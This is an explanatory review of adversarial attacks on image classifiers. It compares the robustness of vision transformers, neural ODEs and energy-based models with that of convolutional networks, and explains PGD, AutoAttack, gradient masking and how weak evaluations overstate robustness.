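# Adversarial robustness of vision transformers, neural ODEs and energy-based models compared with convolutional networks

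## The four kinds of model and what it means to attack them

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label, such as "panda" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier return the wrong label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the usual example, in which a network labels a photograph "Panda" but gives a different answer for a second picture that looks the same to a human. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were the first to report this for deep networks. They searched for the perturbation that most raised the network's prediction error, and found that the same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data.

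Most of what researchers know about such attacks comes from convolutional networks (CNNs), image models that apply small filters at every position of the image. Researchers have since claimed that three other families are more resistant. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another using an operation called self-attention. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) has a hidden state that follows a learned differential equation, which a numerical routine solves. An energy-based model (EBM) gives each input a number, called its energy, which is low for likely inputs.

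Of the three alternatives to convolutional networks, only the ViT replaces the convolution. Image classifiers that use neural ODEs or EBMs usually still contain convolutions. A neural ODE changes how the network computes its depth, and an EBM changes the training objective or adds a step before classification.

### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, the claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. A targeted attack, which must produce a particular wrong label, is harder than an untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong label.

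Capability usually means a distance. An altered image $x'$ counts as an adversarial example for $x$ if the classifier gets it wrong and $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \varepsilon$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is some measure of difference and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation radius. The common choices for $\mathcal{D}$ are norms of the difference $\delta = x' - x$:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

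Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker may change every value in the image, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. An $\ell_2$ limit restricts the overall size of the change, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. A common radius for CIFAR-10 (a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes) is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which lets every colour value move by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range.

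Radii do not carry over from one dataset to another. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used $\varepsilon = 0.25$, eight times as much, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They argued that an MNIST pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the altered digits without difficulty. Robustness on MNIST may be weak evidence of robustness on photographs.

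Norm limits also represent real attackers poorly, since attackers have no reason to respect them. Carlini and colleagues concede this but keep the norms because they make the problem well defined, and because a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. Robustness to bounded changes does not, however, imply robustness to realistic ones.

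A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can use its gradients. A black-box attacker can only query the model, or compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called a transfer attack. The difference in strength can be large. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. Security researchers generally assume that the attacker knows the system, so the white-box figure is the relevant one. However, having the weights doesn't guarantee a good attack. Carlini and colleagues also ask for adaptive attacks, designed for the model or defence under test, and consider an evaluation without them to be of very limited use.

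### Two accuracies and a training objective

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated radius. Papers calculate these shares over different sets of images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) measured clean accuracy on the whole test set of ImageNet (a large benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes) and robust accuracy on adversarial examples made from 1,000 test images. *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2019) attacked only images that the model had already classified correctly. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly and still gets 40 of those right under attack. Its robust accuracy is 40% if all 100 images count and 50% if only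 the 80 do.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, whatever the denominator, because an attack can miss adversarial examples. Random testing is very unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, where a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. This is why researchers are interested in strong, standard attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that scores more than 120 models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An earlier large-scale study had used AutoAttack to retest published defences, and almost all of them were weaker than originally reported.

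Training can aim at the worst case directly. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small on clean images. Mądry and colleagues instead put the attacker inside the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, for example all $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. The inner maximisation is the attack on the current model. The outer minimisation is adversarial training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the examples that the attack has just produced. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no allowed perturbation could fool the model, whatever algorithm the attacker used. In practice nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network, so training uses an iterative gradient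 attack as a stand-in. Mądry and colleagues also found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, which means that a comparison of architectures has to keep an eye on size.

### Why tiny changes are enough

The inner maximum can lie far above the loss that random noise of the same size would cause. A linear score shows why. Let the model compute $s(x) = w^\top x$, a weighted sum of the inputs, and let the sign of the score (after some offset) decide the class. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w^\top \delta$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit the attacker does best by moving each input by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. The score then moves by

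$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. With weights of size 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the shift is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. In a two-class logistic model, that flips a prediction by lowering its confidence from 70% to 47%. If the signs were random, the 3,072 small contributions would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the largest possible shift is $\varepsilon \|w\|_2$, so which weights make a model vulnerable depends on the norm.

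Goodfellow and colleagues tested the effect on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, a model for which the calculation above is exact. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits perturbed at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. They also tried to make a small neural network more robust by adding random noise during training, but this barely helped. Its error rate on adversarial digits was 89.4% without noise, and 86.2% and 90.4% with two different kinds of noise. Training the same kind of network on adversarial examples reduced its error rate on adversarial digits to 17.9%.

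They also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each image, but this explanation has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crosses many regions in which the network computes different linear functions, more than a line in a random direction does. The arithmetic still shows that many small, aligned changes can suffice, but it does not explain how any particular deep network responds to them, so it leaves open whether another architecture might do better.

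### How each family classifies an image

A **CNN** slides small filters over the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum of a neighbourhood of, say, 3 × 3 pixels, using the same weights at every position. The results form feature maps, which the next layer filters again, and resolution usually drops along the way. The network finally produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Every layer is local and translation equivariant, meaning that if an object shifts, its features shift with it.

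A spatially modified CNN keeps its convolutions but has altered sampling, pooling or spatial filtering. Yan and colleagues discuss one example, a network by Xie and colleagues (2019) with extra filters that remove traces of adversarial perturbations from the feature maps.

A **ViT** instead cuts the image into patches and processes them with a transformer, a design from language processing. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach with as few changes to the transformer as possible. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 768 numbers each. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the model adds a learned position embedding to record the patch's place. One further token, which belongs to no patch, collects information for the final classification.

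The tokens then exchange information by self-attention. Stack them as the rows of a matrix $Z$. Three learned matrices produce queries $Q = ZW_Q$, keys $K = ZW_K$ and values $V = ZW_V$, and the output is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V,$$

with $d$ the length of a query or key vector. Each entry of $QK^\top$ measures how well one token's query matches another token's key. The softmax, applied row by row, turns these matches into positive weights that sum to one, and each token receives the average of all the values under its own weights. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, and offsets the growth of the dot products with the length of the vectors. Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel. A small network then processes each token separately,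 and the model repeats the whole arrangement, 12 times in the "Base" version.

After training, a CNN applies the same filter weights to every image, whereas a ViT computes its attention weights from the image itself. Any patch can influence any other from the first layer on. A perturbation can therefore change both the values computed from a patch and the attention weights that determine how much those values affect other patches.

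A ViT still uses a convolution to turn patches into tokens, with a 16 × 16 filter that moves 16 pixels at a time, as Shao and colleagues describe it. According to *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), the patches keep the model biased towards local neighbourhoods, and position embeddings can do the same, since smooth embeddings make nearby tokens more alike. In hybrid models, a CNN computes feature maps and a transformer takes its tokens from them.

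A **neural ODE** is easiest to understand from the residual network, a common type of CNN in which each block adds a correction to its input: $z_{k+1} = z_k + f_k(z_k)$. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, read this as a crude numerical solution of a differential equation, with one step per block, and asked what happens as the steps shrink. In the limit the state follows

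$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z, t), \qquad z(0) = z_{\text{in}}, \qquad z_{\text{out}} = z(T),$$

where $f$ is a neural network with one set of weights for all $t$. There is no fixed number of layers any more. A solver evaluates $f$ as often as it needs, and an adaptive-step solver chooses its step sizes from its own estimate of the error, so that two images may cost different amounts of computation.

The ODE forms only the middle of the classifier, because its output has as many dimensions as its input. The MNIST model of Chen and colleagues first reduces the resolution twice, as does the residual network they compare it with, and then uses an ODE in place of that network's six residual blocks. The two models had nearly the same test error, 0.42% for the ODE model and 0.41% for the residual network, though the ODE model had only 0.22 million parameters compared with 0.60 million. Yan and colleagues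 likewise put a convolutional feature extractor before their ODE and a fully connected layer after it.

An **EBM** defines a probability density over images through the energy $E(x)$:

$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int \exp(-E(x))\, dx.$$

The constant $Z$ is an integral over all possible images, and nobody can compute it for any energy function of interest, so the model gives $p(x)$ only up to a constant factor. That is enough for many purposes, because $Z$ cancels when comparing two images and doesn't affect the direction in which an image must change to become more likely. Langevin dynamics uses only that direction, repeatedly taking a small step down the energy gradient and adding random noise.

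An energy alone gives no label, and there are two main ways to get one. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) derived an energy from the logits of an ordinary classifier and trained the network both to classify images and to model their distribution. They called this a joint energy-based model (JEM). The other way is purification, which uses Langevin dynamics to move the image towards lower energy, in the hope of removing any perturbation, and then passes the result to a separate classifier.

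The energy can be any function that takes an image and returns a single number, but in practice it tends to be a CNN. Grathwohl and colleagues used only Wide ResNets, a standard kind of convolutional network, with only the batch normalisation (a rescaling step between layers) removed. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, define the energy of a deep EBM as a convolutional network with one output, and the classifier that follows their purification step is also a Wide ResNet.

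### What a comparison with a CNN can show

If a ViT resists an attack better than a CNN, the reason may be self-attention or a difference in training, since the two models rarely share a training history. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images had clean accuracy a few percentage points below that of comparable residual networks, and matched or surpassed them only after training on 14 to 300 million images. A pretrained ViT may therefore have learned from ten times as many images as the CNN it is compared with.

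A neural ODE still contains convolutions, so their absence cannot explain any advantage over a CNN. The two networks compared by Yan and colleagues share the feature extractor and the final classifier, have about the same number of parameters and differ only in the middle block. They solved the equation from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ with fixed steps of 0.1, so the nominally continuous model is computed as ten residual steps with the same weights in each. A better score could come from those shared weights, from the larger number of steps or from some property of differential equations themselves. With other solvers, it could also come from the numerical routine, if that routine gives the attacker misleading gradients.

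For an energy-based model, the candidates are the training objective and, with purification, the sampling. A purified classifier chains two convolutional networks with a random process between them, and an attacker who wants exact gradients has to backpropagate through every sampling step.

The choices are also independent in principle. The $f$ of a neural ODE could consist of attention layers, and a transformer could compute an energy. Results for the three families therefore can't be combined into a conclusion about networks "without convolutions", because that description fits only one of them.

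## How strong attacks work and how weak ones mislead

An attack can miss adversarial examples, so robust accuracy measured with a weak attack can overestimate a model's robustness. This risk is greater for unusual architectures because researchers developed the standard attacks on ordinary convolutional networks. Carlini and colleagues warn that any change to the architecture or training is likely to affect how well those attacks work.

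### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks are variants of projected gradient descent (PGD). Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas PGD keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, one step is

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big).$$

The attack starts from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value. It uses only the sign of each gradient entry to move the corresponding value up or down by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then clips each value to keep it within $\varepsilon$ of its original and inside the valid colour range.

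For example, an attack on a colour value of 120 might have a radius of 8 levels, a step of 2 levels and a random start at 123. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 125, then 127, then 128, because the projection cuts 129 back to 128. In a deep network, the gradient's sign may change along the way, so the attack recomputes the gradient at every step. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

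The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single large step. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on this method alone, because a model can resist it almost perfectly and still fail against iterative attacks.

One run of PGD can also get stuck, so attackers restart it from other random points and count an image as robust only if every run fails. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note that repeated runs can often reduce accuracy by 10% or more. Each run also needs enough steps to converge. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks at a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they mention a case that needed a million.

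However, many steps don't guarantee a strong attack. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that with a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few steps. Their variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$. At intervals, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best value has stalled. On average over 43 models, APGD lowered robust accuracy only slightly, from 54.84% under the most effective fixed-step version to 54.00%, both with the usual cross-entropy loss.

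### Why the choice of loss matters

Changing the loss made a larger difference. Cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. With logits $z_i$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i.$$

If the model is very confident in the correct class, $1 - p_y$ and all the other $p_i$ are close to zero, so the gradient is tiny. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a tiny gradient still works unless the computer rounds it to zero. Suppose the correct logit exceeds every other logit by 110. The other probabilities are then about $e^{-110} \approx 10^{-48}$, which is smaller than the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format. The gradient is rounded to zero, and PGD doesn't change the input.

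A model can be so confident that its cross-entropy gradient vanishes without being any harder to fool. For example, multiplying all its logits by 100 makes it far more confident but doesn't change its predictions. Croce and Hein showed this effect on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), whose cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every colour value. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

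A margin loss avoids the problem by comparing the logits directly:

$$L_{\text{margin}}(x, y) = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y.$$

The margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score, is positive exactly when some wrong class outscores the correct one, and its gradient contains no probabilities that could shrink it. Carlini and Wagner (2017) used a loss of this kind to look for the smallest successful perturbation. Their attack maximises $L(x', y) - \lambda \|x' - x\|$ and adjusts $\lambda$ by binary search. The same loss works inside PGD, and in Croce and Hein's comparison it reduced average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 50.42%.

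For a single model, cross-entropy and the margin loss usually give results within a few percentage points of each other, so a large gap is suspicious. Tramèr and colleagues found such a gap in a paper by Hu and colleagues (2019), where PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss. They traced the gap to the attack code, which left out the sign operation, so small gradients produced small steps.

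The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could defeat it as well. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss cancels the scale by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits.

### AutoAttack and gradient-free attacks

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

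- APGD with cross-entropy is a fast, general attack.
- APGD with the DLR loss aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. It covers models on which cross-entropy gives no useful gradient.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, where APGD looks for the highest loss within the radius.
- Square uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square regions of the image, keeps those that improve the attack, and moves to smaller squares over time.

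The table gives Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 defences at a radius of about 8/255. The defences are the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the model by Atzmon and colleagues, one by Pang and colleagues (2020) with a different training loss, and k-winners-take-all, by Xiao and colleagues (2020), which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. All figures are accuracies in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

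| Defence | Clean | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

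On the adversarially trained network, the gradient attacks gave results within half a point of each other, and Square was weaker, as expected, because it uses less information. On each of the other three, at least one attack failed badly. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB had no effect and Square was the strongest single attack. Of the 49 deterministic models in the study, 13 scored more than 10 points below the robust accuracy reported in their original papers.

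SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) is another gradient-free attack, but it builds an estimate of the gradient from the model's outputs. It picks a random direction $v$, measures the loss a short distance $c$ either way along it, and computes

$$\frac{L(x + cv) - L(x - cv)}{2c}\, v.$$

The average over many directions approximates the gradient. Since $c$ is not infinitely small, the estimate describes the loss over a small region, which helps when the loss is jagged. Carlini and colleagues report that SPSA has broken many defences but has many settings that are hard to tune.

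Gradient-free attacks can need more than 100,000 queries per image, whereas AutoAttack allows its gradient-free attack, Square, 5,000. Gradient-free attacks also do poorly on randomised models, where the loss may rise or fall by chance. For one randomised defence with 82.39% clean accuracy, Croce and Hein measured 78.61% accuracy under Square and 48.81% under the gradient-based attack APGD.

Because AutoAttack is slow, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) examined which of its parts matter in *Less is More?*. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images on four models: two adversarially trained convolutional networks, an adversarially trained vision transformer (XCiT-L12), and a network with k-winners-take-all. On the transformer at 8/255, the first attack succeeded on 40.3% of images, and the second raised this to 41.8%. FAB added 0.1 points and Square added nothing, though together they took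 about three quarters of the running time. The results were similar on the two adversarially trained convolutional networks. But on the k-winners-take-all model, adding Square to the other three attacks raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

Melis and colleagues recommend the two APGD attacks alone for standard robust models, and the full set when there is reason to suspect masked gradients. This is sensible for a familiar architecture, but for a new one, a gradient-free attack helps reveal whether the gradients are masked. Their test covered one dataset and one transformer, and no neural ODE or energy-based model.

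### Gradient masking and how to get around it

A model has masked gradients when following them fails to lead an attacker to adversarial examples that exist nearby. The model then appears robust, but a different search would find those examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that had been presented at a leading machine learning conference as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

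One cause is a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding (Buckman et al., 2018) turns each colour value into a row of binary digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the value usually flips no digit, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The standard solution is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the model unchanged in the forward direction but replaces the non-differentiable step with a smooth function when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, a ramp replaces each jump from 0 to 1. If the step is a denoiser whose output closely resembles its input, the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the step did nothing.

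BPDA's approximate gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it can work very well. Thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy at a radius of 0.031 under the attack in its original paper and 0% under BPDA. When thermometer encoding was combined with adversarial training, BPDA reduced accuracy from 80% to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training with the weaker attack, which did not make the model robust to the stronger one.

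Randomness is another cause. If a model resizes or pads each image at random before classifying it, a gradient describes one random draw and may mislead the attacker about the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[f(x; r)] \approx \frac{\nabla_x f(x; r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x; r_n)}{n}.$$

Here $f(x; r)$ is the model's output when its random choices are $r$, and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are separate draws. Xie and colleagues (2018) randomly resized and padded ImageNet images as a defense, and their strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% just by sampling from a much larger set of random choices, which Xie and colleagues had thought was computationally impossible to attack.

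An attack can need both BPDA and averaging over random draws. ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues (2019), drops random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Tramèr and colleagues measured 35% accuracy with BPDA alone and 15% when they also averaged over 40 random draws. Some of the remaining accuracy may reflect real robustness, since they couldn't reduce the underlying classifier's accuracy below 10% even without the random step.

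Very long computations also cause masking. When a model feeds its output back into itself many times, the gradient is a product with one factor per repetition. If each factor is 0.9, the product after 100 repetitions is about 0.00003, and if each is 1.1, it is almost 14,000. Backpropagation also normally stores every intermediate result in memory. PixelDefend (Song and colleagues, 2018), which uses a generative model to clean the image before classification, dismissed a full attack because of vanishing gradients and computational demands, and claimed 46% accuracy. BPDA reduced that accuracy to 9%.

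Checkpointing solves the memory problem and still gives the exact gradient. As Du and colleagues describe it, the attacker saves only the image after each step and the random noise that the step used. To compute the gradient, the attacker goes through the saved images in reverse order, recomputes one step at a time, and multiplies its derivative into the running product. This requires computing every step twice.

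Du and colleagues tested defences that purify images with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. One such defence had a published robust accuracy of 70.64% under an attack using approximate gradients. Du and colleagues measured 45.69% using exact gradients and averaging over 20 draws. Clean accuracy was about 89% in both evaluations, but they come from different papers, so the gradients may not explain the whole difference. The same attack method applies to purification with energy-based models.

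An exact gradient can still vanish or explode, and checkpointing doesn't prevent this. For such cases, Athalye and colleagues suggest BPDA or a change of variables that limits the attacker's search to images the repeated computation would leave unchanged. The numerical solver inside a neural ODE can also hide the gradient.

### Warning signs

A reader can often spot a weak evaluation without running any code. The signs in this table come mainly from Athalye et al. and Carlini et al.

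| Result in a paper | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack is stuck or its step size is wrong |
| A gradient-free or transfer attack beats the white-box attack | The model masks its gradients |
| Random noise finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | The gradient attack is not working properly |
| Accuracy stops falling as the radius grows, and never reaches zero | The attack is failing, since with no limit it could swap in an image of another class |
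| Accuracy still falls when the number of steps doubles | The attack had not converged, so the reported accuracy is too high |
| The margin loss does far better than cross-entropy | The cross-entropy gradients are vanishing, or the code has an error |

At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

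A defence's own paper sometimes shows signs that its attack was too weak. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy under its white-box attack but 67% under a transfer attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, because a gradient-free attack may be weaker on average and still fool the model on images where the gradient attack failed.

Surviving a transfer attack proves much less about a model's robustness than failing one. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks usually can't refute a claim of 50% robustness or less.

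Passing all these checks doesn't show that a model is robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the five signs listed by Athalye and colleagues are not a sufficient test, because defences based on random noise can mask gradients without showing those signs. Carlini and colleagues say their own, longer checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient.

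### Why AutoAttack is not an adaptive attack

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, by an attacker who knows how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, so it does not meet this definition. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimal test.

The difference can be large. AutoAttack left k-winners-take-all with 18.50% accuracy in Croce and Hein's study and at most about 14% in that of Melis and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues found that the defence's loss around an image stays flat and then jumps, even when the input changes by less than 0.1%, so they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step of their attack. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version of the defence to 0.16%. The three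 studies may not have used the same trained network, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

An attack also needs the right objective, even when nothing masks the gradients. Yin and colleagues (2020) trained one detector per class and classified each image by the detector with the highest score. Their attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but the prediction stays the same if every detector's score rises equally. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised the score of one chosen wrong class relative to the others, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. The defence was one of thirteen they examined, nearly all of which had already undergone some kind of adaptive evaluation. They weakened all thirteen with existing techniques, but no single attack would have worked on every one.

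*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the same cycle of defences and successful attacks. It still lists adversarial training among the methods that hold up empirically, but notes that this training scales poorly with model size and doesn't carry over to other threat models.

Models that iterate or sample at test time are especially hard to evaluate with a fixed attack. AutoAttack uses whatever gradient the model's code provides, so it still runs and returns a result if that code approximates the gradient or cuts it off partway. Attacking these models can also take a lot of computation. For randomised models, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients per step, or 2,000 gradients per image over 100 steps. If the model takes 1,000 sampling steps to classify an image, the attack needs two million forward steps, plus the backward passes. This gives evaluators a strong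 incentive to shorten the sampling or approximate the gradient, and either can make the model look more robust than it is.

Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Tramèr and colleagues found that one randomised classifier misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time when they submitted the same image repeatedly. An evaluator who stops at the first error would count some of these chance mistakes as successful attacks. Du and colleagues avoid this by saving the attacked images, purifying many copies of each, and judging the attack by the classifier's average output.

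## Vision transformers and CNNs trained in the ordinary way

In 2021, several research groups attacked ViTs and CNNs trained without adversarial examples and concluded that the ViTs were more robust. The advantage they measured largely disappears at the perturbation radii researchers normally use. The models also differed in size and training, not only in architecture.

### The results of 2021

Shao and colleagues report the largest advantage. They attacked published models, as trained by their designers, with 40-step PGD and with AutoAttack. The table gives percentage accuracies for some of the models they tested. In the model names, S and B stand for "small" and "base", and 16 is the patch width in pixels.

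| Model | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.001 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.001 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.003 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 55.4 | 48.1 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 76.7 | 63.4 | 59.8 | 26.0 | 0.1 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1 | 37.1 | 12.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Swin-S | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 41.9 | 34.5 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
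| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 42.4 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VGG16 | 71.6 | 26.3 | 16.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

T2T-ViT merges neighbouring tokens step by step before passing them to the transformer, and Swin restricts attention to local windows. ConvNeXt is a CNN with design features borrowed from ViTs. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches like a ViT but mixes them using learned weights that are the same for every image, instead of attention. VGG16 and ResNet50-32x4d are older CNNs.

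Shao and colleagues' headline figures are 59.8% for ViTs and 16.7% for CNNs. The 59.8% comes from a ViT trained with a sharpness-aware method, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The pretrained ViT-B/16 without this training scored 39.8%, and the comparison included no CNN trained this way. SEResNet50, a CNN with a form of attention across its feature maps, scored 21.6%.

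The ranking also depends on the attack. Under PGD, Swin-S and T2T-ViT-14 were well ahead of ResNet50-32x4d, but under AutoAttack Swin-S fell behind it and T2T-ViT-14 was level with it. Self-attention alone didn't guarantee an advantage even at the smallest radius. Larger training sets don't seem to explain the gap, since a ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images had only 8.1% accuracy under AutoAttack.

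Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) used 20-step PGD and even smaller radii in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*. Their table shows the percentage of images that each model got wrong under attack, so lower is better. A radius of 1 is one colour level, or 1/255.

| Model | 0.1 levels | 0.3 levels | 0.5 levels | 1 level | 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
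| ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 22.6 | 63.6 | 86.5 | 97.5 | 99.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 29.2 | 68.3 | 87.1 | 96.8 | 99.5 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 29.5 | 63.4 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 35.8 | 86.3 | 97.9 | 99.5 | 100 |

The gap between the pretrained ViT and ResNet-50 narrows from 23 points at 0.3 levels to 2 points at 1 level. At 3 levels, a one-step attack fooled a larger ViT, ViT-L/16, on 67.3% of images and ResNet-50 on 93.9%, while PGD fooled both on every image.

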